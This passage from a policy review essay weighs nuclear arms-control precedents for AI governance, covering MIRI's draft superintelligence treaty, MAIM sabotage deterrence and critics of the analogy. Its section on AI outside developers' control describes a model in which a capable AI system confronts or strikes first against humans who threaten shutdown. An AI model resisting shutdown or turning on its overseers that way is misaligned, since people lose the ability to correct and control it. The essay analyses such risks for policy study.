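Washington and Beijing took a small step of this kind in November 2024, when Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A group of experts from both countries has now built on that principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). The group worries that an AI system might disrupt the network through which a government commands its nuclear forces, or carry out a military cyberattack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that leaders might have only minutes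 to decide whether the other government had attacked. Preparing for such a crisis could help prevent an accidental war, and doesn't require agreement about superintelligence.

The campaign group ControlAI wants to start with modest steps and build towards an international organisation for AI. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. SALT did not shrink the arsenals, but it let each side check the other with satellites and similar means, and so rely less on inspectors. ControlAI credits this with building the trust that made later reductions possible. For AI, it suggests beginning with shared technical standards, shared code and independent audits. The organisation would come next, to fund safe uses of AI and help prevent the spread of dangerous systems.

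The sequence is sensible, but two parts of the argument are weak. ControlAI calls the sovereignty that states give up in arms control "largely symbolic", but the Soviet Union's objections in 1946 were about hidden factories, uranium supplies and who would have the bomb, none of which was symbolic. Shared code could also do harm if it helped more developers build the systems a treaty was meant to prevent.

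### Draft treaties on superintelligence

A few researchers have drafted such treaties. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. Most of its fifteen articles are accompanied by nuclear or chemical precedents.

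MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book gives much less argument for its claims that a treaty is the best response and that governments must adopt one now. The draft agreement fills some of that gap. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that delay will make chips harder to track. They also argue that one country acting alone would gain little, because a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

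The draft bans the development of superintelligence and limits the computing used to train AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

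These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap existing ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. They would allow exceptions for safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars.

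Governments would enforce the limits by controlling the chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. By the draft's calculations, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use could not be verified. Members would also monitor chip factories and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

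Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. An international technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and the council would act by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Once the council called for an inspection, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country could face up to twenty inspections a year. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates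 for the veto by protecting whistleblowers and by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

Limits on computing would not be enough alone, because better methods let developers get the same results with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, results that take 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways of training across scattered computers. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations.

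In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the level of computing at which the policy stops working. The research ban is meant to keep the agreement from reaching that point. It is also one of the hardest parts to enforce because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some kinds of research.

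The draft agreement mainly restricts the creation of more capable AI models, so people could still use existing ones, including in weapons and cyberattacks. Governments could not recall models whose weights are already public. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, and they warned that controls would have to become more invasive if that changed. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a treaty adopted today would probably have to require monitoring of how people use models as well as how they train them.

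The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last perhaps decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems, which concern making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke surveyed comparable treaties, including the NPT and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and found that none set conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

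The two proposals also treat withdrawal differently. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that members could respond before an outsider caught up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which a departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. That would make withdrawal much safer for everyone else, but a government determined to race would have little reason to comply.

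As a final safeguard, the draft allows members to impose sanctions, sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb facilities if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. They must limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what they are targeting, and stop once the threat has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate. These rules also cover countries that never joined, even though those countries would not have promised to accept an attack.

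MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that states might attack a superintelligence project even without a treaty, and that the agreement reduces this danger by giving them other options first. That is plausible if the violator is a small state with a secret data centre, but less reassuring if it is the United States or China, since each has nuclear weapons and could veto a finding against itself. In 1946 Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann criticised Baruch's fight over the veto on similar grounds, arguing that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation would collapse whether or not it had a veto. The remaining members could then threaten war, but they could do that without a treaty.

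## The case for preventing an AI race by deterrence

MIRI's draft treaty treats sabotage and bombing as a last resort, but other writers start with the threat of sabotage and leave treaties for later. They think the superpowers restrained themselves mainly because each could destroy the other, so they see mutual vulnerability as the part of the nuclear record to copy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the nuclear age in a similar order. The United States first tried to lock in its early advantage, the Soviet Union began to close the gap in the early 1960s, and mutual vulnerability came before the main treaties.

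*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for preventing an AI race by deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

### How MAIM would work

The argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons and defences so advanced that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them.
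2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, and if the state lost control of the system they would be in danger anyway.
3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed.
4. They could do so, because frontier AI depends on huge, conspicuous data centres and on companies with weak security.
5. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing, so it holds back.

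The threatened actions escalate from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest action gives the other government a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will behave roughly like this whether or not anyone recommends it. They also want governments to make the standoff safer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that states should explain which projects would provoke them, discuss those limits with their rivals, and accept inspections. It also says that states should not protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The original paper suggests building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

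Two other policies accompany deterrence. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under competitiveness, a country would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces so that it does not fall behind. Nonproliferation is in some tension with deterrence, because only a narrow range of security levels would serve both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls the standoff a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, points out that security would have to be strong enough to stop other groups from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work.

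MAIM's proponents predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that it would become "the default regime" as governments recognized the possibility. There is little sign of this yet. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), an essay for the think tank RAND, finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI.

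### Comparison with mutual assured destruction

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response? | A nuclear attack | A rival's approach to dominance through AI |
| Can the other side see it? | Usually, and quickly | Partly, through spying or inspection |
| Can the target recover? | Perhaps not for generations | Probably, after a delay |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, since sabotage could fail or start a war |
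| When does the response come? | After the attack | Before the feared harm |

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy identified seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), they judged that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are doubtful. One missing feature is attribution, because a government may not know who sabotaged its project.

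Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this applies the wrong test. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM stops a project before it does harm, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They are right that an attack can set a project back even if nobody knows who was responsible, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and an anonymous warning is hard to understand. The Iranian precedent is also limited, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

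The trigger is harder to define than a nuclear attack. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and build their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a state could approach this point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. No obvious line separates the research that AI already does from full automation.

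Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is limited because a rival's AI research, unlike a national blackout, could cross the threshold without anyone outside the project noticing.

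Jason Ross Arnold examines this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to observe. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that cost relatively little to develop. Arnold fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and take it for a race to superintelligence, or that they might miss a real breakthrough.

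MIRI warns that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to detect it and respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. MIRI thinks that even with more time, the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because governments would need inspections to know when the threat was justified. Hendrycks and Khoja would have governments start with spying, and they expect the pressure of deterrence to make governments more willing to accept inspections later.

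Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, but MIRI reports that it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. After an attack, a developer can restore an earlier copy of a model and continue training. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. A few exercises prove little about real governments, but they show how the plan could lead to a slower race rather than prevent one.

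Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest data centres are expensive and hard to hide, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. Both could be right, since a state may be able to disrupt a few essential facilities but not shut down an industry. Whether that disruption would be enough depends on what dangerous progress requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a large initial training run would be fairly easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very hard to detect or prevent.

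### When a rival would prefer sabotage to waiting

Suppose the United States is ahead in AI and China's leaders must decide whether to sabotage the most advanced American project. They value a lasting balance of power at 1, American domination at 0 and a major war at −1. Sabotage would stop the project but carries a 10 per cent chance of war. Let *p* be the chance that the project would lead to domination if China left it alone.

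- Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0, or 1 − *p*.
- Sabotage is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8.

If sabotage carries a 10 per cent chance of war, China's leaders prefer it once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. If the chance of war were 30 per cent, sabotage would be worth only 0.4 and they would wait until *p* passed 60 per cent. The threshold also rises if sabotage might fail. With a 10 per cent chance of war but only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, it is about 36 per cent.

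Now suppose they don't know how far the Americans have got. A project close to superintelligence would have an 80 per cent chance of bringing domination, and one far from it would be harmless. If they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the project is close, *p* is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, so they attack, even though the project is probably harmless. If they put that chance at 20 per cent, *p* is 16 per cent and they wait, despite the one in five chance that the project is close.

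A reliable inspection would help both countries. In the 30 per cent case, China could choose to attack only if the inspection showed that the project was close, which would raise its average result from 0.8 to 0.94. The United States would no longer have a harmless project sabotaged. But openness can also do harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress skimp on safety, making a catastrophe more likely.

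Uncertainty can also discourage sabotage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a rival may doubt whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States is on course to achieve it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If China's leaders thought each of these was 50 per cent likely, given the ones before it, *p* would be only 12.5 per cent and they would wait. Whether doubt makes an attack more or less likely depends on whether it raises a low estimate of the danger or lowers a high one.

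MAIM must also make the leading state hold back. Suppose American leaders value holding back at 1, domination at 2, and losing the project to sabotage at 0.9. If sabotage works nine times in ten, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.01, slightly more than holding back. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the same objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose rivals sabotage it, because both lose the programme.

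If sabotage also has a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, again valued at −1, racing is worth only about 0.81 and American leaders do better to hold back. The risk of war then deters them, but it also makes China reluctant to carry out its threat. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without numbers, arguing that if sabotage can only delay a project, an effective threat would probably have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to escalate.

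Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project and might choose less alarming methods of research. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race increases the risk of escalation, as deterrence does, but adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, since someone who has not heard about the threat cannot take it into account.

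Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) estimated how likely MAIM was to work in practice. It gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, there was a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the odds fall when a plan needs several plausible things to happen.

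### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". The superpowers were relatively safe because neither could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both remaining able to strike first. MAD left cities exposed but kept weapons protected. An AI project is a bit like both a city and a weapon, since its owner fears losing it and its rivals fear what it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues want it exposed so that the threat of sabotage is credible, while Mazarr wants it protected so that nobody is tempted to attack.

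Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch rival programmes closely, keep up in AI, and make its data centres and essential services harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington threaten sanctions and diplomatic penalties against states that steal or sabotage American AI. Unlike MAIM, which would use deterrence to keep AI projects vulnerable, this proposal would use it to protect them from attack.

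The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so that no country gains overwhelming power at once. Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do research at machine speed. Resilience makes good sense if Mazarr is right, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a well-protected project could be impossible to stop.

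Patell and Guest would rather make losing the race less frightening. If the United States convincingly promised to leave China alone, China's leaders might value coming second at 0.7 instead of 0. In the earlier example, they would then wait until *p* passed two-thirds. But the promise would have to hold after the United States had become far more powerful and perhaps changed its leaders, and an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it later. Patell and Guest therefore think reassurance is hard if American dominance is certain, but more feasible when rivals are unsure about it.

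### AI outside its developers' control

Governments have territory, citizens and power to lose. Rivals can tell a government what would provoke retaliation, and the government can avoid it by backing down. An AI system acting outside its developers' control might not value anything that people could threaten, and copies of it might be running in many places. Its developers' government could not make it back down, so retaliating against that government would come too late to help.

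Hendrycks and Khoja direct MAIM's threat at the government before it builds such a system, so MAIM does not depend on deterring the system itself. They argue that the danger of losing control gives even allies a reason to intervene. This answer is reasonable if other states recognise the danger in time. MAIM would still only give researchers time to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and as Delaney observes, the value of a slowdown depends partly on whether they succeed.

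A long standoff could make that work more difficult. *Against racing to AGI* warns that rival states would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and help police the other. Training AI systems for those purposes might encourage power-seeking.

Threatening the AI system directly could be worse still. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between a highly capable system and human authorities. If the system expects to gain more from cooperation than from confrontation, it will cooperate as long as people trust it, although each side may still attack if it expects the other to. If it expects to gain more from confrontation, it will turn on people even when they trust it, which gives them a strong reason to shut it down first. A threat to shut the system down can make confrontation more attractive, because a system that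 expects an attack has more to gain by acting first.

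## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Several specialists in arms control and military technology think nuclear history is a bad place to look for ways to control AI, though supporters of both treaties and deterrence draw on it. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks Afina and Lewis (2023) replied in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the same rules to work.

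### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Strict limits on nuclear technology therefore cost most economies fairly little. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every industry, and they insist that it is not a weapon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to industrialisation in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Commenting on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the writer Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have good reason to destroy it. Patel replies that, by the same logic, governments could have seized any factory during the Industrial Revolution. Free societies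 banned or regulated particular dangerous uses of industry, and Patel would do the same with AI.

A ban on harmful uses restrains people who intend harm, but it does much less about a system that escapes its developers' control, since nobody chose that use. Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND analysts who criticised MAIM, argues in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that this problem has no nuclear equivalent. Cold War planners feared that a doomsday device might go off by accident, but the device had no aims of its own. Nuclear security means controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its developers.

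In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has a fairly clear boundary between peaceful and military uses. A power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor plutonium extracted from spent fuel, and the United States has based nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on that distinction. By contrast, an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

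The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this makes the nuclear boundary look too neat. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the boundary fell, and that diplomats and engineers had to negotiate it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a patient government can come very close to a bomb without breaking any rules. Even so, inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, while nobody has a comparable measurement that separates a harmless AI model from a dangerous one.

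Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old-fashioned bomb transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". This is a good argument against nuclear-style rules for AI in general, but it is much weaker against MAIM and the draft treaties, which are mainly about superintelligence.

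### Companies and copies

States built nuclear weapons in secret and still control them, but Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that the US military now depends heavily on civilian innovation, so the US government may fear that strict rules for AI companies would weaken its own forces. Nuclear scientists who advised on arms control often worked on government programmes, whereas many AI experts have commercial interests in the technology they assess.

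However, private ownership is partly a matter of policy, which can change. The Modern War Institute notes that Abraham Lincoln took over the American telegraph network during the Civil War, and suggests that in a war with China the government could compel AI companies to support the military.

AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons, and governments will find that hard to change. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Afina and Lewis stress that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces of such materials. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move across a border unnoticed. A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy once its developer publishes it, and Klyman and Piliero add that a little further training can cheaply remove its safeguards.

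Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They doubt that advanced chips qualify, because smugglers already take them to China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Most treaty proposals depend on AI requiring scarce physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero, who also criticize the nuclear comparison, disagree with Horowitz and Kahn and regard this requirement as the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power needed to build AI models.

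### Evidence of the danger

After Hiroshima, people could see what an atomic bomb did to a city. Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear weapons posed a known, measurable danger from early on, and that fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons for creating the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, in June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

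This contrast overstates how well experts understand the nuclear risk. They have been arguing about the worst case for eighty years. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, but Scouras's assessment contradicts those calculations.

Hiroshima also produced less agreement than the critics suppose. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped the early rules thought they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up. Asterisk quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have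 them within ten years. Exporting countries tightened their controls only after India's nuclear test in 1974, and inspectors gained wider powers only after Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991.

Rules for AI need not fail just because experts disagree today. But the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strong, with several alarming events along the way, and there may not be that much time for AI. Asterisk also identifies a more basic disagreement. In 2023 there was no consensus on which AI activities were unsafe, whereas IAEA inspectors know what a safe reactor and a meltdown look like.

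Some of the worry has become less speculative since then. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, quotes leading technologists who warned in July 2026 that "they could be close to automating AI research". This is still a prediction of danger, which cannot substitute for an event like Hiroshima, but AI systems already do some of this research.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to the image of sudden, total destruction that nuclear war evokes. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, because the damage would spread through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways. That comparison suits the harms the article discusses, such as disinformation and political polarisation, but it doesn't fit an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover well, since either could be quick.

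### What the critics would do instead

| Critics | Models they prefer | What they would introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Afina and Lewis | The US Food and Drug Administration, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Telecommunication Union | Staged release of AI products, with audits and risk assessments; an international body to gather evidence and assist negotiations |
| Horowitz and Kahn | The Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Law of the Sea | AI standards for particular sectors, mostly through existing institutions |
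| Klyman and Piliero | The Outer Space Treaty, the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, safety rules for dangerous biological research | Limits on AI in influence operations; notice of large training runs; state responsibility for companies; risk assessments before deployment |

A regulator like the Food and Drug Administration could keep a dangerous product off the market, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before asking to sell it, and a loss of control might begin during that time. Common standards are easier in aviation because every government wants aircraft to land safely. A government that hopes to gain a military lead through AI has less reason to follow one.

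Klyman and Piliero deal with rivalry more directly, because they would limit what states do with AI even where nobody can limit the technology. Their precedent is a 2015 pledge in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although both countries kept the ability to carry them out. They also want the United States and China to share safety technology, and for this they use a nuclear precedent themselves. American officials shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But according to research by Jeffrey Ding (2024), which Hatz cites, sharing a more complex safety technology requires more trust between the two sides, since explaining how it works can reveal secrets. This qualifies the precedent, because AI safeguards may well be more complex than coded locks.

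### Doubts about the nuclear success

Klyman and Piliero think today's policymakers can hope for only "a fraction of the success" their predecessors had with nuclear weapons. Other critics doubt that those predecessors were so successful. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, points out that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals. Since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, the United States has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

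All three countries are also adding AI to their nuclear command systems. Kimball fears that commanders with little time will trust wrong answers that a machine presents as certain, or will choose from a list of responses that omits the most sensible one. AI would then increase the nuclear danger that optimists cite as proof that AI is manageable. McNamara also notes that writers on AI turned to arms control just as it was falling apart, after the United States had left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and Russia had suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

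*The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. If luck prevented some nuclear wars, a government that credits its own skill may take bigger risks with the next technology. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* treats the bomb as an example of failure. When it was invented, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat, but states built it anyway and still have it. AI could also be built and kept despite similar disagreement.

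The optimists' argument requires both that nuclear arms control succeeded and that the newer technologies resemble nuclear weapons. Doubts about the nuclear record challenge the first premise, and the list of differences challenges the second. The two criticisms are in tension, however, because if the world failed to control nuclear weapons, AI's being different might be good news. Rehman, for instance, notes that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through economies, which could give governments time to adapt that they did not have in 1945.

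### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison still has some use. For the review of 43 works, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then checked the reference lists of those that qualified. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw on nuclear history or theory explicitly and in enough depth, and make recommendations.

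The 43 works fall into four areas:

- **Early control of a new technology.** Ord (2022) studied Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project and concluded that AI developers cannot leave safety work until the last moment, because key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.
- **Security strategy.** Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined models of arms races and patent races. They found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.
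- **International institutions and agreements.** Hickey (2024) drew on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles to argue that verification will require technical ways of telling permitted AI systems from restricted ones.
- **Safety rules within countries.** Trout (2024) looked to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance.

Hatz finds that nuclear comparisons can be useful even when nobody can copy the nuclear policy. Concepts such as deterrence and stability help people describe a rivalry precisely, and failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. The comparisons also make bold options easier to discuss.

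Hatz's selection method limits what the review can prove. A search for authors who drew recommendations from nuclear history was bound to find people who thought it useful. The review shows how they use the comparison but does not test whether their recommendations are good. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI, but most of the insight in those cases comes from knowing about AI.

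Still, Hatz has a good answer to the claim that these differences make nuclear history irrelevant. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear history is the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other. They also value nuclear concepts because AI researchers already understand them, but this is a weaker reason, since people can confidently misapply a familiar idea.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that the right approach to governance depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to obtain and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. For systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better guide. The largest training runs fit the nuclear description fairly well, but a model can move into the second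 group as soon as its developer publishes the weights, because others can then obtain it easily.

Private ownership, civilian uses and disagreement among experts make agreement on AI harder. But governments can regulate companies, and they limited nuclear technology despite its civilian uses and long before everyone agreed about it. Asterisk concludes more modestly that dangerous technologies do not always spread, because many countries could have built the bomb and chose not to. None of this supports the prediction that AI will go well because nuclear weapons did.

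Copying is a more serious problem for the prediction. The superpowers built far too many warheads for forty years but could then dismantle most of them, because they still had them all. Nobody can recall a published model, so governments could not correct the same mistake with AI. The nuclear record also contains no example of people controlling a weapon that might resist them, so it provides almost no evidence about whether they could.

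## What the warhead counts measure

The optimists base their argument on a fall of about 86 per cent in the world's usable nuclear warheads between 1986 and 2018. Governments keep most of the underlying numbers secret, so the figure comes from outside estimates. Published versions of those estimates differ, sometimes on the same web page.

### Two peaks for 1986

HumanProgress gives a 1986 peak of 64,449 warheads, which is the military stockpile and leaves out retired warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the peak at about 70,300. This figure is the total inventory, which adds the retired warheads that are still intact. FAS is a research organisation whose estimates most other writers use.

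Retired warheads explain most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,277 of them in 1986 and lists none for the United States until 1988. Adding 4,277 to 64,449 gives 68,726, about 1,600 short of 70,300. Later revisions to the estimates probably account for the rest.

Either series gives a fair percentage change if the first and last figures both come from it. The usable stockpile rose from 9,305 warheads in 2018 to 9,745 in 2026. The total inventory fell from 14,485 to 12,187 over the same period. The 2018 total is an FAS estimate quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*.

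| Figures compared | Fall from 1986 to 2018 | Fall from 1986 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile with stockpile | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| Total with total | 79.4% | 82.7% |
| Total in 1986 with stockpile later (mixed) | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| Stockpile in 1986 with total later (mixed) | 77.5% | 81.1% |

In 2018, a comparison that mixed the two series could be wrong by about eight percentage points. The possible error is smaller now because the United States and Russia have dismantled many retired warheads, which has brought the two series closer together. Dismantlement is also why the total number of warheads has kept falling since 2018 even though the number of usable warheads has risen.

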